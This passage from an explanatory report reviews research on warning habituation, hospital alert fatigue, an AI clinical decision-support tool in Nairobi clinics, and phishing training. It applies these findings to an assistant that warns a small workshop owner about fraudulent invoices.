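The participants in that experiment saw the box only once. To test repetition, the researchers asked other people to dismiss the same box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, the line that the attractors drew attention to only counted how many boxes the person had dismissed. Then, without notice, it changed to an instruction to press the other button. Only 14% of people with the ordinary box obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared. With the designs that delayed people, between 43% and 73% obeyed, and the share was highest among those who had to retype the line.

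Bright colours did much worse under repetition. A version with yellow text on black had cut suspicious installations to 39% when people saw it once. After many repetitions, only 15% of the people who saw that version noticed the new instruction, almost the same as with no highlighting. A design that does well in a brief user test may therefore be useless within a week.

Everyone in the repetition test had seen the box many times, so the researchers couldn't tell how much repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who saw it less often. With no attractor, more repetition reduced the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Some attractors also became less effective with repetition, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not.

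But retyping also took users the longest, even on harmless requests. In another experiment, a box asked for access to the computer. When the request was harmless, 57% of people granted it if the box was ordinary, compared with 23% if they had to retype the permission, though the retyping group had only 30 people. Lengthening the delay from five to ten seconds reduced harmless grants about as much as suspicious ones, so the longer wait did not help people tell the two apart and seems only to have made them give up more often.

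Retyping or dragging across text also helps only if the text shows the danger. Anyone who retypes "Miicr0s0ft" will probably notice the zeros. But if the workshop owner had to retype the account number on the invoice, they would copy the fraudster's digits and learn nothing. It would be better to have the owner drag across the words "this account is new", or choose between two accounts to find the one the workshop has paid for three years.

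### How ordinary notifications wear out warnings

Even a new warning can have less effect, because habituation can spread from one message to another that resembles it. Psychologists call this generalisation. It matters because ordinary notifications far outnumber warnings. One analysis of 40,191 Android users found that they received an average of about 26 notifications a day.

In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation to routine messages generalises to a security warning. They had 600 people online sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs under time pressure. After each picture, a small box showed the participants their score, and they had to press "continue". Once, a security message appeared instead of the score. Half of the participants saw it after the first picture, before any score boxes had appeared, and the others saw it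 after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

Two of the messages looked much like the score box. One asked for permission to use the person's location, and the researchers' estimates imply that about 25% of people clicked through it at the start and 46% after 14 score boxes. The other asked to install a browser extension, and the rate rose from about 25% to 39%, but this increase is significant only in a one-sided test. The rate did not change significantly for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and one about opening a file with macros.

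Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck in place of a security message. They responded to it about as fast after the fifteenth picture as after the first, so general tiredness was probably not the cause. The researchers concede that people might also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

Another difficulty is that the four messages differed in more than appearance. Even at the start, only about 3% of people clicked through the message about saving a program. They may have resisted it because it seemed more dangerous or made no sense in a task about Batman, and not because it looked unfamiliar.

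*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, addresses the question more directly with two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. Habituation again spread from notifications to warnings, but designers could reduce the spread by making warnings look different or having users interact with them differently. The authors argue that habituation can spread even in people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification, because it happens without their awareness. If so, telling users to take security messages seriously won't be enough.

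### When every message looks alike

Many chat assistants show all their output in the same column and typeface. The workshop owner might see "I've filed the delivery note", "I've renamed the folder" and "This supplier's bank account is new" in identical boxes with identical buttons. If habituation spreads as these experiments suggest, the routine messages could lead the owner to tune out even the first fraud warning. The same would apply to an AI agent that uses one approval prompt for both trivial and serious actions.

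The assistant should therefore give payment warnings an appearance and a required action that it uses for nothing else. Colour alone is unlikely to stay effective, judging by the yellow text. A distinct warning makes the software somewhat less consistent, and designers value consistency because it makes software easier to learn. Changing the warning every time would also prevent users from learning what a genuine one looks like, which could help a criminal fake one.

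A language model could also easily reword each warning, but users who have stopped reading warnings probably wouldn't notice. The polymorphic warnings in these studies changed their colours, symbols and movement, not their wording. In the app store experiment, the fixed warning kept the same design while its text varied, because each app asked for different permissions, and adherence still fell to 55%. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' repetition test, 86% of people with the ordinary box missed a new instruction in a familiar place.

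Rewording might help more in a conversation, where people came to read the text and a rewritten message can differ in length and shape. A fair test would run for several weeks and compare four groups: fixed text in a fixed box, reworded text in a fixed box, fixed text in a changing box, and reworded text in a changing box. Researchers would also have to check that the rewording preserved the meaning. If a model writes "this account is new" on Monday and "you may wish to review the payee details" on Thursday, the wording varies, but the second message omits the fact that the owner needs.

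## What do hospital alerts show about false alarms and hard stops?

Hospital software has interrupted doctors with warnings for more than twenty years and recorded how they respond. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's file. It may warn of an allergy, a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys, or a bad interaction with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. Other alerts remind doctors of care that is due, such as a flu vaccine.

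Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many overrides are sensible. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, the most common reasons for overriding an alert were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The table gives the range of results for five kinds of alert.

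| Kind of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Part of the spread probably exists because each study judged by its own criteria. One of the larger differences a hospital can control is which alerts it shows. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined primary care practices that had screened their interaction alerts beforehand. Doctors there accepted 40% of the alerts, and experts judged 68.2% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of the alerts they saw.

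Few researchers have measured alert fatigue, though people often blame it for high override rates. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified a measure, which was the number of alerts. As an example of how override rates can mislead, they cite a study in which doctors wrongly overrode alerts about drug interactions more often than any other kind, but overrode some other kinds more often overall. General fatigue should affect all alerts about equally, so those doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. To detect fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

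### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose the software checks 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100, or 1%, contain an error. It catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound orders. Doctors then see 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, because 5% of 9,900 is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, which makes the positive predictive value about 15%. The general formula is:

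positive predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *d* is the share of errors the software catches, *b* is the base rate of errors, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound orders the software flags. The next table keeps *d* at 90% and varies *b* and *f*.

| Base rate of errors | 10% of sound orders flagged | 5% flagged | 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 8% |
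| 1% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 49% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

Catching more errors hardly changes the share of alerts that are correct. With a base rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 17% of alerts would be correct even if the software caught every error. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would triple that share.

A doctor who judged all 585 alerts perfectly would override 495 of them, or 85%, which is more than the average in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review. An override rate of 80% therefore doesn't prove carelessness. But a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would also be right 85% of the time, and would rarely get feedback that distinguished this habit from good judgment.

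The same arithmetic applies to the workshop's assistant. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, fewer than 2% of warnings from a detector with these error rates would be correct. If the detector checked only payments to new or changed accounts, and 5% of those were fraudulent, about half its warnings would be correct, provided its error rates stayed the same for this group. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how much worse a missed fraud is than a needless phone call.

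Real alerts can be useful even less often than the 15% in the example. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Many of the others were for real interactions that the doctor was already managing, for example by monitoring the patient's blood. Similarly, an assistant's warning about a changed bank account can be correct but still waste the owner's time if the owner has already phoned the supplier.

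### Does workload or repetition wear doctors out?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, which is much like habituation. The data came from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

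Clinicians with more patients or more visits showed no detectable difference in the share of alerts they accepted. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, which were reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance varied too little to draw firm conclusions about them.

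Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study and found no sign of desensitisation, as acceptance did not decline over time. This seems to conflict with the app store experiment, in which an unchanging warning lost much of its effect within three weeks. One possible explanation is that clinicians were already habituated to the new reminders because they had seen the same format thousands of times. Six reminders is also a small sample. Ancker and colleagues cite a study with a different result, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

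The researchers observed existing differences between clinicians rather than assigning alerts at random. Clinicians who get more reminders also tend to have sicker patients, and the adjustment for this may have been incomplete. A doctor might also reasonably dismiss a repeated reminder because they settled the matter last time, which has little to do with fatigue. Either way, it would help if the software stored the doctor's answer, as Chrome does when a user bypasses a certificate warning.

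Timing may matter too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' data appeared at that moment.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

If doctors override even important alerts, a hospital could make overriding harder. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose the dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely.

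Penn Medicine describes the design as a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual practice. The trial involved 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals. The desired result was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of an alert. This happened for 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group.

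After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

The trial's main measure could not detect this problem, because it counted an abandoned order as a success even when the patient urgently needed the drug. The 194 hard stops prevented roughly 85 more reorders than usual practice would have. Whether this did more good than harm depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have bled. The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the hard stop seemed so certain to work that it would be unfair to deny it to the control group.

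The hospitals then relied on a pharmacist, who calls to discuss whether to change the prescription. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A phone call can let such exceptions through quickly, while an inconvenient form slows every case equally. If the workshop's assistant blocked all payments to new accounts, the workshop would likewise need someone who could release a genuine payment the same day.

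Alerts that are easier to dismiss have also occasionally caused harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But in one hospital study, infections after heart surgery rose once an alert began prompting doctors to shorten preventive courses of antibiotics.

### Do doctors respond better to fewer alerts?

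Hospitals can instead remove the alerts that rarely matter. A trial introduced software in nine Dutch intensive care units that warned only about drug interactions that pose a high risk in intensive care. The units switched to it at different times, in random order, allowing a comparison across 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations with the tailored alerts.

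This is good evidence that a short list of alerts can change what doctors prescribe. It is weaker evidence that removing alerts helps, because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the new software added warnings there.

Hospitals can also grade alerts by severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes how Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded its alerts, compared with 34% at the one that did not. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a rate of exactly 100% suggests that doctors may have been unable to override those alerts.

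*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted alerts reduce medication errors and the injuries that drugs cause. There is little evidence on how drug interaction alerts in particular affect patients' health. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found eight.

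### An AI assistant that checks every visit

The closest test of an AI assistant that comments selectively took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and treat on their own after three years of training and an internship. In 2024, Penda gave them an assistant called AI Consult that commented on a case when they clicked a button. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, they used it in only 21.7% of visits over eight months, although use rose from 4% to 47%. One risk, according to the evaluation, is that overconfident clinicians will not ask for help.

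Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes each time a clinician finishes a section. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern produces a red pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge but can still overrule.

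Penda set the thresholds by giving the model written definitions and examples of each colour. In early tests, red alerts about missing details in the patient's history appeared too often, so Penda made that rule more lenient, though a missing temperature or blood pressure still produced a red alert. Getting the timing right also took several attempts. Alerts that appeared as the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had often explained the treatment by then and found it awkward to take back. Without the green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way.

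Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made errors, first during a month when they were getting used to it and then during seven weeks when Penda actively coached them.

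| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers, which surprised many of them. But Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement. Because only clinicians with AI Consult received this coaching, the study measured the combined effect of the alerts and the coaching.

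AI Consult also had an advantage over most drug alerts because errors were common. The reported reductions imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. When errors are that common, even a mediocre detector will often be right. The alert colours were still informative. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 54% of those that ended with yellow, but still in 34% of those that ended with green. Two physicians who rated the same notes also agreed only modestly more often than chance.

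### Did the clinicians learn or tune out?

AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but was still 40% among the others.

Clinicians with AI Consult also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which at least one section was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common errors. Their notes also grew longer, so some may only have learned what to write down to avoid alerts, but physicians who didn't know about AI Consult also rated the clinicians' decisions as better.

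By the measure Ray and colleagues propose, this is the opposite of alert fatigue, at least over eleven weeks. However, an average can hide differences between clinicians. The tenth who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged. The alerts also lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 with it.

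A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

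The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and some patients clearly benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

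The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%, so false alarms can't explain most of the cases in which they didn't fully follow it. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice, so a log that recorded only whether clinicians changed anything would not have shown most of the unjustified responses. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to see how it performed in routine care.

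## Do phishing exercises make people more careful?

Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from alerts that pointed out their mistakes. Many employers try to teach caution in a similar way by sending staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who falls for one sees a web page that reveals the test and explains how to spot such emails. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run these exercises monthly.

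The fake email in a phishing exercise tests how many people click. Those who learn that they failed are reminded that phishing exists, and a web page is meant to teach them what to look for. An employee who closes the page at once still gets the reminder, so an exercise might make people more careful even if nobody reads the lesson.

### Warnings helped, but lessons seemed to backfire

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each employee received eight fake emails at random times. A third of the employees saw a short warning above each fake email that it looked suspicious. Another third saw a detailed warning that also gave reasons, such as a link that didn't lead where it appeared to. The rest saw no warning.

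Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times (about 10% of emails), compared with 1,427 times (about 3.6%) for those with the short warning and 1,289 times (about 3.3%) for those with the detailed one. Click rates did not differ significantly between the two warnings, which suggests that the reasons in the detailed warning added little.

The experiment probably overstates how well the warnings work. The company put them only on its own fake emails and not on other messages its filter classified as suspicious, so employees never saw a false alarm. The fake emails also arrived only about once every two months, so employees had little chance to get used to the warnings.

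Half of the employees saw a lesson whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email, for instance by entering a password. The lesson pointed out the signs they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, which they could skip. These employees clicked more often than the half that saw no lesson (3,593 times against 3,087), and more of them clicked on two or more emails (801 against 647). The number of repeat clickers is the better comparison, because nobody saw the lesson before their first mistake.

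Lain and colleagues suspect that the lesson created a false sense of security. In a questionnaire that 151 employees completed, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. The explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire can't show that the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked more.

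### Few people read the lesson

A later trial found a small benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly exercises in 2023, using ten fake emails. The hospital group randomly assigned each employee to one of five conditions for the whole study. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a static page or an interactive set of questions, with advice that was either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for. The last column of the table is a simple average over the ten emails.

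| Lesson | Closed at once | Median time on the page | Completed | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (error page) | – | – | – | 13.8% |
| General, static | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| General, interactive | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Tailored, static | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% | 12.0% |
| Tailored, interactive | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% | 12.1% |

On average, the lessons lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

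A lesson that people close within seconds can't teach them much. Employees don't seem to have closed the lessons because they were tired of them, since they completed only 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of later ones. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better, as people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who saw one but never completed any. Completing a static lesson made no significant difference, and each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

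These comparisons have a selection problem. People who finish a lesson may be more conscientious to begin with, and only people who keep failing can complete several lessons. Ho and colleagues reply that if conscientiousness explained the result, people who finished static lessons should also have done better. But finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, so people who did may have been more conscientious than those who only had to scroll to the end of a page. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and those given interactive lessons clicked about as often as those given static ones. Interactive lessons might still help if more people finished them.

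### Is it the reminder that works?

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from its effect as a reminder. They sent 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland three fake phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who fell for one saw a lesson immediately, and others received it the next morning. Instead of a lesson, another group received an email from the IT department, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group never learned that they had failed.

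The table covers employees who failed a test and had at least one more to come. It counts a test as failed only if the employee submitted login details.

| What happened after a failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next morning | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Immediate lesson and warning email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

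The warning email worked about as well as the immediate lesson, and adding the lesson to the email did not significantly improve results. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the periodic reminder rather than the content.

Their interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, are consistent with this. Almost none of those who saw the lesson went through it. One closed it "as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test". The few who read it said they already knew the advice, and several blamed their mistakes on time pressure and the volume of email.

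However, the experiment never tested a reminder alone. The warning email also contained a threat and went to the manager, so employees may have become more careful because they wanted to avoid embarrassment. The numbers are also small, since 7.9% of the control group in the table is ten people.

If the lesson works mainly as a reminder, its effect should fade. Lain and colleagues suggest that this is why their study found a benefit when others had not. Its emails arrived closer together than those in the earlier study, which sent eight over 15 months. Fading could explain why a lesson had no effect in that study, but not why people who saw one did worse.

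In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues showed staff at a Norwegian hospital a message before the fake email instead of after it. The message was meant to make people notice the conflict between knowing a risk and taking it anyway. Of the 32 people who saw the message, 44% clicked, compared with 65% of the 34 who did not see it. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

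### Why do the studies disagree?

*Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the value of these exercises still "a hotly-debated topic". Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the fake emails are to spot. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes a test in which 12,511 employees of a financial technology company each received one email, rated for difficulty on a scale from the US standards agency NIST. People clicked on 7% of the easy emails and 15% of the hard ones. A company could therefore roughly halve its click rate by switching from hard emails to easy ones, even if its employees had learned nothing.

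The employees in that study had taken a video course, the same course with interactive practice, or no course beforehand. Neither course significantly changed how often they clicked or reported the email. The control group was small, though, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group for 12 months. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to take a short course before resuming work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether the drop came from learning or from a change in the emails.

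This is the most favourable of the recent results, and compulsory lessons may well work better than optional ones. But every employee was in the programme, so we can't know how the rate would have changed without it. One of the 31 fake emails fooled 36% of its recipients, while eight fooled fewer than 1%. Staff turnover and summer holidays also affected the monthly figures.

Tóth and colleagues credit immediate feedback with keeping about 70% of people who fell for one email from ever falling for another. But in Lain and colleagues' 2021 study, where half of the employees saw no lesson, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again. Many people who make an occasional mistake will not repeat it in the next few tests, even without a lesson.

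In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied repeat clicking across 17 phishing exercises with 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Some of this gap exists because certain people are always more likely to click.

After adjusting for differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people. The low estimate supports this, since the adjustments remove nearly 90% of the apparent effect, but at the high estimate they remove only about 40%. The analysis also cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click, because everyone who clicked saw a lesson.

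The suggested explanation is that people may learn clicking is harmless when it leads to a friendly page and nothing bad happens. This resembles the false sense of security in the 2021 study. The increase was somewhat larger among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page than among those who left within ten. It almost disappeared when the page combined emotional or similar psychological framing with instructions for reporting the email. The university did not assign these pages at random, so other features of those exercises could be responsible.

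Studies also count different things as failure. In the 2024 experiment, the immediate lesson reduced how often people submitted login details but not how often they clicked. A study that counts only clicks, as Ho and colleagues' did, could miss such a benefit. In many earlier laboratory studies, volunteers spent several minutes on the lesson, which helps explain why those studies found better results.

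Exercises may be more useful for finding out whether staff report attacks. Employees in the 2021 study kept using a "report" button for 15 months with no sign of tiring, and about 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes. In Rozema and Davis's study, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of the cases examined, with or without training. A fast report lets the employer protect the rest of the staff, even if many of them would have clicked.

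### How employees feel about being tested

Phishing tests can damage trust between staff and employers. Ho and colleagues cite some studies in which employees welcomed the exercises as practice, and others that found more stress and less confidence. In the 2021 study, a test message impersonating the chief executive caused so much confusion that the company cancelled that test.

Most of the employees interviewed in 2024 approved of the exercises, but they had volunteered to take part, and their company had run such exercises for years. Some still misunderstood the exercises. One thought the lesson page was "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us". Another was sure that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with announced drills, in which the email is labelled as a test and includes a request to practise reporting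 it.

### A warning before the payment or a lesson after it

The workshop owner sees the warning next to the changed account number before sending the money. It concerns this particular invoice, so the owner doesn't have to remember anything. A phishing exercise gives its lesson only to people who have already made a mistake, and they must apply it weeks later to a different email. The lesson could help with frauds the assistant fails to detect, but these trials give little reason to rely on that.

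If the assistant explains a mistake afterwards, it should put the essential point in the first line, since many people will leave within seconds. It should also say whether it stopped the payment or the money has gone, so that the owner doesn't assume the explanation means the money is safe. When nothing urgent remains, the explanation can wait until the next morning, because the delayed lesson did at least as well as the immediate one.

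Sending the owner fake invoices would be riskier, because the owner relies on the assistant to be truthful about payments and might come to dismiss a real warning as another test. An announced drill, such as asking the owner to find and call the supplier's old number, would avoid this.

Some protection doesn't depend on attention. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers would rather see organisations invest in two-factor authentication and in password managers that work only on the correct website. The assistant can compare the account number on every invoice with past payments instead of teaching the owner to do it.

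## Is it better to steer people or to teach them?

Phishing lessons try to change what employees know. An assistant could instead steer the workshop owner by making the safe action the easiest one. For example, it could pre-select a "verify first" button beside the invoice, so that pressing Enter brings up the phone number already on file for the supplier instead of sending the money. Or it could teach the owner to call that number whenever a supplier's bank details change, a rule the owner can use anywhere.

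The button is a nudge, because it steers behaviour, and the rule is a boost, because it builds a skill. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) offers a practical way to tell the two apart by removing the intervention. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. For the workshop, that would mean removing the button for a month and seeing whether the owner still phones suppliers.

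Even the button could also work as a boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that a nudge does so if people meet it repeatedly and it leaves them with a routine, which they think can happen. Warnings are a mixed case too. They distinguish long-term boosts from short-term ones, which help only in the situation at hand, and think the short-term ones largely overlap with "educative" nudges such as warnings and reminders.

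### When each one fits

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare two ways to get people to save for retirement. A nudge called Save More Tomorrow asks employees to commit now to saving more out of future pay rises. It relies on two weaknesses, people's reluctance to give up money today and their tendency to leave arrangements alone. A boost would instead teach people simple rules. In one study they cite, owners of very small firms learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. This improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course did. By the same logic, the rule "phone the old number" should help the workshop owner more than a lecture on how criminals break into mailboxes.

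*When to consider boosting* (Hertwig, 2017) sets out conditions for choosing between nudges, which steer people, and boosts, which teach them. Nudges suit people who lack the motivation or ability to learn something new. Boosts are safer when the designer doesn't know what people want or when people want different things, because a default will then be wrong for some of them and they may keep it anyway. Boosts are also better if the behaviour has to carry over to other settings, or if the designer may not act in people's interests.

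The invoice example meets conditions for both steering and teaching. Almost no owner wants to pay a fraudulent invoice, so the designer can be confident about the goal, and the owner can use a pre-selected button without having to learn anything. But knowing the rule also protects the owner if the next fraudulent invoice arrives by post, or if they pay it through the bank's own website, where there is no button.

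Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, offer a stricter checklist, which makes nudging questionable if any one of several conditions holds. One condition is that private companies can create harmful choice environments. Taken literally, this would make nearly every default in commercial software questionable, including a button that requires an honest owner to make one phone call. The conditions are more useful when weighed against each other.

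### How large are the effects of nudges?

The best-known estimate of how well nudging works comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022), which combined 447 effects from 212 publications. On average, the groups with and without a nudge differed by 0.43 standard deviations (a Cohen's *d* of 0.43), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If the results follow a bell curve, about 67% of nudged people do better than the average person without the nudge, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect.

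Mertens and colleagues also found moderate publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results get published and others do not. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. They reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of which results go missing, giving more weight to the models that predict the data best, and the overall estimate fell to 0.04.

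| Type of nudge | Example | *d* before correction | *d* after correction | Plausible range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Telling people what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Structure | Changing the default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| All nudges | | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

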